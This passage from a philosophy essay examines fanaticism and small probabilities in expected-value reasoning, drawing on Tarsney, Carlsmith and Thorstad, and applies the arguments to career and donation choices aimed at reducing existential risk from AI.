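Russell then links X and Y with an extra coin. If it lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many lives as W. If it lands tails, they swap outcomes. Each still has its specified odds, but together they always create twice as many lives as W, which is what two copies of W create. Two copies of W would therefore have to be better than themselves.

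This doesn't refute fanaticism, because its defenders can restrict separability to lotteries with finitely many outcomes. Russell agrees that they can rebuild arguments for fanaticism that way. But defenders then need to explain why distant galaxies should be irrelevant in finite cases and not in infinite ones. Russell says he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true.

### Rounding down to zero

A more direct escape is to ignore very small probabilities. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton revived the idea in 2019. Monton argues that you only live once, so you won't live long enough for long shots to average out. At one-in-a-billion odds, you would need about 693 million independent tries for an even chance of at least one success.

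Wilkinson replies that this may be a good reason for caution about your own life, but that countless people make moral decisions, and their decisions together can provide the repetitions. He admits this reply isn't decisive. It is another version of the large-team argument, so Carlsmith's replies to that argument apply here too.

Wilkinson is more convincing when he questions the intuition that small chances don't matter. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. If we instinctively treat a 1% chance as zero, trusting that instinct would lead us to dismiss B as well.

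Simple versions of the proposal also have a technical flaw, which Beckstead and Thomas describe. Whether a probability is small depends on how finely you divide up the outcomes. Suppose you draw one ball from an urn of a billion, and each ball saves a different person. Each particular rescue has a one-in-a-billion chance, so the proposal would have you ignore every one, even though you are certain to save somebody.

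As a repair, Beckstead and Thomas suggest ignoring only the very best and very worst results of each option, up to some fixed total probability, except to break ties. This handles the urn case, but small differences in probability around the cut-off then matter enormously. Improving 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the cut-off would be no better than improving one life with a probability just above it.

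### A case against both sides

In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, the most recent full treatment of the problem, Tarsney (2026) rejects both fanaticism and its strict opposite. Tarsney argues that fanatics can knowingly end up with less than they could have had. Suppose you can choose between two St Petersburg tickets, and the first pays more than the second however the coin falls. If you take the first, you can exchange your prize, once you have seen it, for a fresh ticket that is slightly worse than either. A fanatic values a fresh ticket above any prize, so she knows she would make the exchange whatever she won. She therefore takes the second ticket to avoid ending up with the fresh one, even though she would have won more in every case by taking the first and keeping her prize.

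A view that rejects fanaticism has to cover more than choices between a sure thing and a long shot, because in real life both options are usually uncertain and the long shot only moves a little probability from a bad outcome to a good one. So the view should say that a large enough sure benefit always beats a small enough shift in probability, but Tarsney shows that this principle leads to a circular ranking of options.

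Suppose an urn holds a million balls, and whichever one you draw will save a million people. I offer to add one person to every ball if you let me remove a million people from ball 1. You would gain a sure life and lose a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million, so if you always favour the sure life at those odds, you accept. I then make the same offer for each remaining ball in turn, and you accept every time. By the end, every ball has gained a million people and lost a million, so you are back where you started, even though you considered each trade an improvement.

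People with a bounded utility function would refuse some of these offers, so they avoid the circle. But that means they sometimes prefer a tiny shift in probability to a sure benefit, as in the case where enough people in history had lived well. Bounding utility therefore removes less fanaticism than it seems to.

Tarsney is also less worried than most about losing ex ante unanimity. He describes a pair of infinite lotteries that give every possible person exactly the same chances, even though every outcome of one is better than every outcome of the other. If equal prospects for everyone made two options equally good, we would have to be indifferent between these lotteries, which is absurd. He also gives a finite case, in which a black hole is about to destroy the Earth and we can build only one of two escape ships. The first ship works if the universe is full of other civilizations, as one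 physical theory holds, and the second works if a rival theory is true, on which we are almost certainly alone. The theories are equally likely, and everyone's chances are the same whichever ship we build. Tarsney thinks it is reasonable to prefer the second ship, because building it makes intelligent life much more likely to survive somewhere.

This case helps Carlsmith because it offers him a reason to give up unanimity that is unrelated to avoiding fanaticism. But the reason is that how one life matters can depend on what happens to the others, and his urn argument for B assumes that it doesn't.

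Tarsney concludes that rationality permits a range of attitudes. You may have any bounded utility function that ranks better outcomes higher, including one proportional to the number of lives up to some incomprehensibly large figure. You may also leave some long shots unranked, provided you plan ahead so that you never end up with an option plainly worse than one you turned down. Carlsmith dislikes leaving options unranked. In part 3 he imagines God settling any choice you refuse to make by throwing the two lotteries to his dog, Fido, and picking the one Fido drools on more, and he asks why you would leave the choice to Fido.

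On Tarsney's view, Carlsmith may choose B and still refuse the one-in-a-billion gamble. But Tarsney doesn't say where the ceiling should be, and he acknowledges that his view may offer too little guidance.

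## Bets whose odds nobody knows, from a garden to AI risk

Carlsmith admits that lives and urns are "easy mode" for EUM, because you can count lives and everyone agrees on the chance of drawing ball 1. His last example has neither advantage. You have grown a beautiful garden, and you plan to go for a walk this afternoon. At the village pub, which isn't the most reliable source, you heard that a family of deer is passing through and eating people's gardens. If they come while you're out, they will eat yours, but if you stay home you can shoo them away.

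Suppose you would give up your next ten walks to save the garden from certain destruction, and a walk is worth the same to you with or without a garden. If the best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst has 0, each walk is worth 0.1.

| | Deer come | Deer don't come |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | Walk, no garden: 0 | Walk and garden: 1 |
| Stay | Garden, no walk: 0.9 | Garden, no walk: 0.9 |

If p is the probability that the deer come, walking has an expected utility of 1 − p and staying has 0.9, so walking is better if p is below 10%.

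Carlsmith argues that even if nobody can put a number on p, you will still either go or stay. If you want your choices to fit EUM, going means treating the probability as less than 10%, "whatever the words you're saying in your head". Likewise, if you're sure the chance is 1% but insist that walks and gardens are too different to compare, going out implies that you value a walk at least 1% as much as the garden.

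A single choice reveals little about either number if you are unsure of both. If the garden is worth g walks and staying has a chance p of saving it, you give up one walk by staying and save the equivalent of p × g walks on average. Staying therefore implies only that p × g is more than 1. You might think that the chance is 1% and the garden is worth 150 walks, or that the chance is 10% and the garden is worth 15, since p × g is 1.5 in both cases.

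You can tell these apart by looking at other choices. Suppose you could win $1 million either if the deer come or if you draw ball 1 from an urn of 20. The urn gives you a 5% chance, so you should pick it if you think the deer have a 1% chance of coming, and pick the deer if you think they have a 10% chance. Or suppose you can see the deer at the gate, and keeping them out would take 20 walks. You should do it if the garden is worth 150 walks to you, but not if it is worth 15. Carlsmith thinks there are probably facts about how you would choose in such cases, even if you never face them. On his view, you are always assigning probabilities and values, and the question is how much responsibility you take for them.

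Carlsmith addresses his argument to people who already want to be consistent with expected utility maximization (EUM). It shows only what they are assuming about the deer, and that assumption may be wrong. He accepts that some people forecast such things much better than others. Similarly, someone who devotes her career to a long shot is treating its odds as good enough, but her choice is no evidence that they are.

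### Refusing to compare

You could also deny that you have to rank the two options. Suppose you can't say whether walking or staying is better, and you probably still couldn't if someone offered you a dollar to walk. If you had thought the options exactly equal, the dollar would have made you prefer walking, so you seem not to have ranked them, even as equals.

In part 3 of the series, Carlsmith argues that such gaps can cost you money. Suppose you start with a walk and a dollar. You can't rank that against staying, so you are willing to swap. You can't rank staying against a walk without the dollar either, so you swap again and end up a dollar worse off. If you refused to swap things you can't compare, you would miss the chance to gain a dollar by trading the plain walk for staying, then staying for the walk with a dollar. Tarsney's requirement to plan ahead avoids both problems. When you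 give up the walk with a dollar, you plan never to accept the plain walk afterwards.

Carlsmith's objection to leaving the choice to God's dog is less convincing in the garden example, because you can believe that neither option is better and still decide to go.

A gap may also come from the probabilities. In Adam Elga's *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, a stranger pulls three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Many philosophers think your degree of belief that the next thing will be toothpaste should be a range here, such as 10% to 80%. If you had the same range for the deer, staying would be the better choice at every probability in it above 10%. But your range might easily run from 2% to 30%, which gives no clear answer.

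Elga thinks probabilities should be exact, and he uses two bets to show why. One pays you $15 if the deer stay away and costs you $10 if they come, and the other does the reverse. If you take both, you gain $5 whatever happens. But if your probability is a range from 10% to 80%, each bet on its own has a negative expected value at one end of the range, so you seem free to refuse both, one after the other. Anthony DiGiovanni, who defends ranges, replies that choosing an exact number means giving some considerations more weight than others for, at best, a very weak reason.

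Not knowing the odds matters more when a bet could do harm. Philosophers call it *cluelessness* when we can't tell whether an action's total effects are good or bad. Attempts to slow down AI may be an example. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith supports some of them because they would give researchers more time. But he worries that they could also concentrate power or give authoritarian governments an advantage, and so make things worse overall.

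Many people who use ranges of probabilities say that one option is better than another only if it is better under every probability assignment they consider reasonable. A commenter on *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* defends this rule for comparing total effects, but adds that you can have other reasons for a choice. You don't need to know the total effects of kicking a puppy to know that you shouldn't. Such reasons are less help to someone choosing a career for its total effects on the world.

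In *#152* (2023), a podcast interview by Wiblin, Rodriguez and Harris, Carlsmith suggests a way to act despite this much uncertainty, which he calls "wisdom longtermism". He recommends trying to bring about a wiser and more capable civilization, which could then answer the questions we can't, and concentrating on decisions that can't wait. He doesn't think this is perfectly safe, and says we should give up hoping for a theory that guarantees our actions won't backfire.

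### A career against a 1% risk

Carlsmith gives another example of a long shot that can be worth taking, which is devoting your career to an existential risk of 1%. Here 1% is the chance of the catastrophe, whereas in option B it is your chance of success. Your chance of being the one who prevents the catastrophe is far smaller.

Suppose 10,000 people spend their careers on a 1% risk of catastrophe and together lower it by a tenth, or 0.1 percentage points. If they all contribute equally, each lowers the probability by 1 in 10 million. Counting only the 8 billion or so people alive today, each saves 800 lives in expectation. Suppose one of them could instead have earned more elsewhere and given away $20,000 a year for 40 years. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in January 2025 that its most cost-effective program saves a life for about $3,500. At that price, the donations would save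 about 229 people.

On these assumptions, the career is better even if future generations don't count. But if the 10,000 people remove only a hundredth of the risk, the career saves 80 lives in expectation, and donating is better. Donating is also better if the work is fairly likely to backfire, a risk that option B didn't carry. If your career has a 1 in 10 million chance of preventing the catastrophe and a 0.8 in 10 million chance of causing it, the expected number of lives saved falls from 800 to 160.

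### The bet on AI

In his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith estimated the risk from AI by breaking it into six steps and giving each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones had happened. He gave 65% to the first, that it will be possible and affordable to build the relevant kind of AI by 2070, and 40% to the third, that AI that doesn't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than AI that does. Multiplying all six probabilities gave a risk of about 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%.

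When he left Open Philanthropy in 2025, Carlsmith wrote that AI has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. He had spent much of the previous year working out the most promising plan he could find for making superintelligent AI safe, and the work had made him more pessimistic. The plan works only if the problem is easier than he expects, or if less capable AIs solve it in time.

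A higher total risk improves an individual's chance of preventing catastrophe, but by less than you might expect. If 10,000 people could remove a tenth of a 10% risk, each would lower it by one in a million, ten times as much as before. But a high risk may also mean that the problem is hard. One way to model this is to assume each career shifts the odds of catastrophe by the same small proportion, which lowers its probability, p, by an amount proportional to p(1 − p). This amount is about nine times as large for a 10% risk as for a 1% risk, but only 2.8 times as large for a 50% risk as for a 10% risk. At 90% it is no larger than at 10%, because a small push rarely changes the outcome when catastrophe is that likely.

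David Thorstad's *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025) quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill on whether a bet like this is Pascalian. They suggest that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. Nobody calls it fanatical to wear a helmet when cycling 35 miles, which carries about a 1 in 1,000,000 risk of death.

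That is a reasonable thing to say about society as a whole. But a 40-year career that costs $100,000 a year uses only 1/250 of the billion dollars, so at the same rate its chance of success is 1 in 25 million. The helmet example shows that people don't treat such small risks as zero, but wearing a helmet is a much smaller sacrifice than devoting a career. Still, this bet differs from the mugger's, where the tiny probability was that his story was true at all. Here, many informed people think the danger is large, and the individual's odds are tiny mainly because so many people share the work. Whether that makes the bet easier to accept may depend on how much you want to make the difference yourself.

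Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic show how far a real career is from option B. He thought it might be the best way for him to help, and he wanted to find out by trying. His work would be to help decide what Claude's character and values should be. He had doubts about that work because most of the danger may come from AIs that disregard whatever their designers intended, and better intentions won't fix that. He believes that Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation, but also that it has a serious chance of playing an important part in human extinction.

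He also gives weight to his own interests. When a reader asked why he would accept shares in the company, he mentioned donations, but also financial security, helping his family and perhaps having children. He has no common unit for comparing these, just as there was none for walks and gardens. But unlike someone who has drawn a ball from an urn, he can learn more as he goes, and he says he will leave if he decides the move was a mistake.

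### Where the large numbers come from

GiveWell gave a reason to distrust high estimates in a 2011 post by Holden Karnofsky. If you start with some idea of how much good projects usually do, a rough estimate should move you less than a precise one. Suppose true effects follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If you estimate a project's effect as x, and your estimate has a standard error of s, you should expect its true effect to be

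x / (1 + s²)

An estimate of 10 with an error of 1 shrinks to 5. With an error of 10, it shrinks to about 0.1, and an estimate of 100 with an error of 100 shrinks to 0.01. If the error grows as fast as the estimate, larger estimates shrink to smaller values.

This is a good answer to the mugger, but it depends heavily on the bell curve, which makes an effect of 10 almost impossible from the start. A few efforts actually do vastly more good than the rest. Tarsney mentions Norman Borlaug, whose work on crops arguably saved more than a billion people from starvation, and notes that the measured cost-effectiveness of social programs is also very uneven. He argues that uncertainty can even raise an estimate. If you think the future might hold 10¹⁷ people but could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, the average of 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ is about five times your original guess.

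The largest numbers depend on how long humanity would last if it survived this century. If the risk of extinction is r in every century, we can expect to survive (1 − r)/r more centuries after this one, which is nine if r is 10%. If the risk is one in a million per century, we can expect about a million more. The table applies this formula to Greaves and MacAskill's billion dollars, assuming 10 billion lives per century and their minimum chance of success.

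| What a catastrophe would cost | Lives at stake | Expected lives saved by $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 8 billion | 80,000 |
| Also future people, with a 10% risk every century | 98 billion | 980,000 |
| Also future people, with the risk falling to one in a million | 10¹⁶ | 100 billion |

Health programs would save about 286,000 people with the same money, if they could use that much at $3,500 a life. At these odds, the AI spending would save fewer lives in expectation if you count only people alive today, but far more if you also count future people and the risk is about to fall.

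The idea that existential risk will fall, known as the time of perils hypothesis, is one of Thorstad's main targets. He points out that the version behind the largest estimates combines several strong claims: risk must be very high now, drop by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and then stay low for a million years or more. Some people defend the hypothesis by saying that it surely deserves some nontrivial probability, such as 1%, and that 1% of an astronomical number is still astronomical. Thorstad objects to this argument, which he calls the "nontrivial probability gambit".

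His first complaint is that people can use the gambit to support any story. He invents a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and has to listen to Christmas carols forever, and gives it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. There are countless such stories about the far future and they can't all be true, so most of them must have tiny probabilities. A story needs evidence before it gets 1%. His second complaint is that each appeal to a 1% chance divides a bet's value by 100. In the table's last row, the AI spending is about 350,000 times as good as the health programs. Two separate appeals would reduce that to 35 times, and a third would leave the health programs ahead.

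The philosopher Richard Chappell, whom Thorstad criticizes, replied that he was making a point about how expected value works, and that showing the arguments for a hypothesis are inconclusive doesn't justify ignoring it. With the numbers in the table, the time of perils contributes more to the expected value than the steady 10% risk unless its probability is below about 1 in 110,000. Chappell also denies that Thorstad's low starting probabilities are the default that everyone else must argue against. Another commenter, David Mathers, added that there is a reason to favor the time of perils that doesn't apply to the time of carols, which is that people generally want humanity to survive and so are likely to work towards it.

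Chappell and Mathers are right that the carols are a poor comparison, but this doesn't justify a figure of 1%, or even 1 in 110,000. Their point may also matter less than either side suggests. Even if the risk never falls, as in the table's middle row, the AI spending does more than three times as much good as the health programs. That lead would disappear if the billion dollars had a 1 in 400,000 chance of success instead of 1 in 100,000, and nobody can measure the difference between those odds.

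### When cautious theories choose the long shot

Tarsney argues that if we knew the probabilities, someone who dislikes long shots often wouldn't be free to refuse them in practice. His argument doesn't assume EUM, only *stochastic dominance*, the principle that you should prefer an option if it gives you at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some.

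If you count only the people you save, B doesn't dominate A, because A gives you a better chance of saving at least one. But suppose you care about the total number of good lives in the world, and without you it is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 1 million. A makes the difference in reaching a target of, say, 500,000 only if the world would otherwise have fallen exactly one life short, which has a one-in-a-million chance. B makes the difference if the world would have fallen short by 1,000 lives or fewer and you also draw the right ball. The chance of both is 1% of 1,000 in a million, or ten in a million. B is therefore ten times as likely as A to make the difference, and it also saves ten times as many lives in expectation.

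In this example, A is still better for targets below about 100, because so few totals are beneath them. Tarsney's result therefore requires extreme totals to become unlikely only gradually, with no cutoff. If they do, and there is enough uncertainty, B is better for every target. Rhoda must then choose B even though she squares her probabilities, and so must someone with a bounded utility function. But neither has to choose B if she cares only about the lives she saves herself.

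Tarsney thinks we really are this uncertain, because we know so little about how many animals have ever lived and whether their lives were good. If your uncertainty about the world's total value spans about 10¹⁴ human lives, a long shot with a large enough prize dominates saving one person for certain when its chance of success is above roughly 1 in 10¹⁴. It is a little odd that uncertainty about ancient animals should affect where you donate, especially after Wilkinson's complaint about the ancient Egyptians. Someone who maximizes expected value can ignore that uncertainty when choosing between the two options.

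Tarsney then compares spending $3,500 on saving one life with spending it on preventing extinction. For a cautious estimate, he assumes that the risk of extinction this century is 1%, that a tenth of this risk comes from biotechnology, and that $250 billion would remove a hundredth of that tenth. So $3,500 has about a 1.4 in 10¹³ chance of preventing extinction. If humanity then has only a 1 in 100 chance of fulfilling most of its potential, the figure falls to 1.4 in 10¹⁵, which is below the threshold. A more optimistic estimate, in which $100 billion lowers the total risk by a full percentage point, gives 3.5 in 10¹², which is well above it. Tarsney thinks the long shot is probably the better choice, since even a 1% chance that the optimistic estimate is right would be enough to favor it.

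Tarsney's view lets you refuse more extreme demands, which fall below the threshold. For example, at any moment you might be carrying, without symptoms, an undiscovered disease that could wipe out humanity, so someone who maximized expected value might have to wear full protective equipment to work every day and never go to a restaurant.

His argument assumes you can assign an exact probability to each outcome. If your probability range for the $3,500 runs from below 1 in 10¹⁴ to above it, or includes a chance that the money makes extinction more likely, you can't use stochastic dominance to choose between the options.
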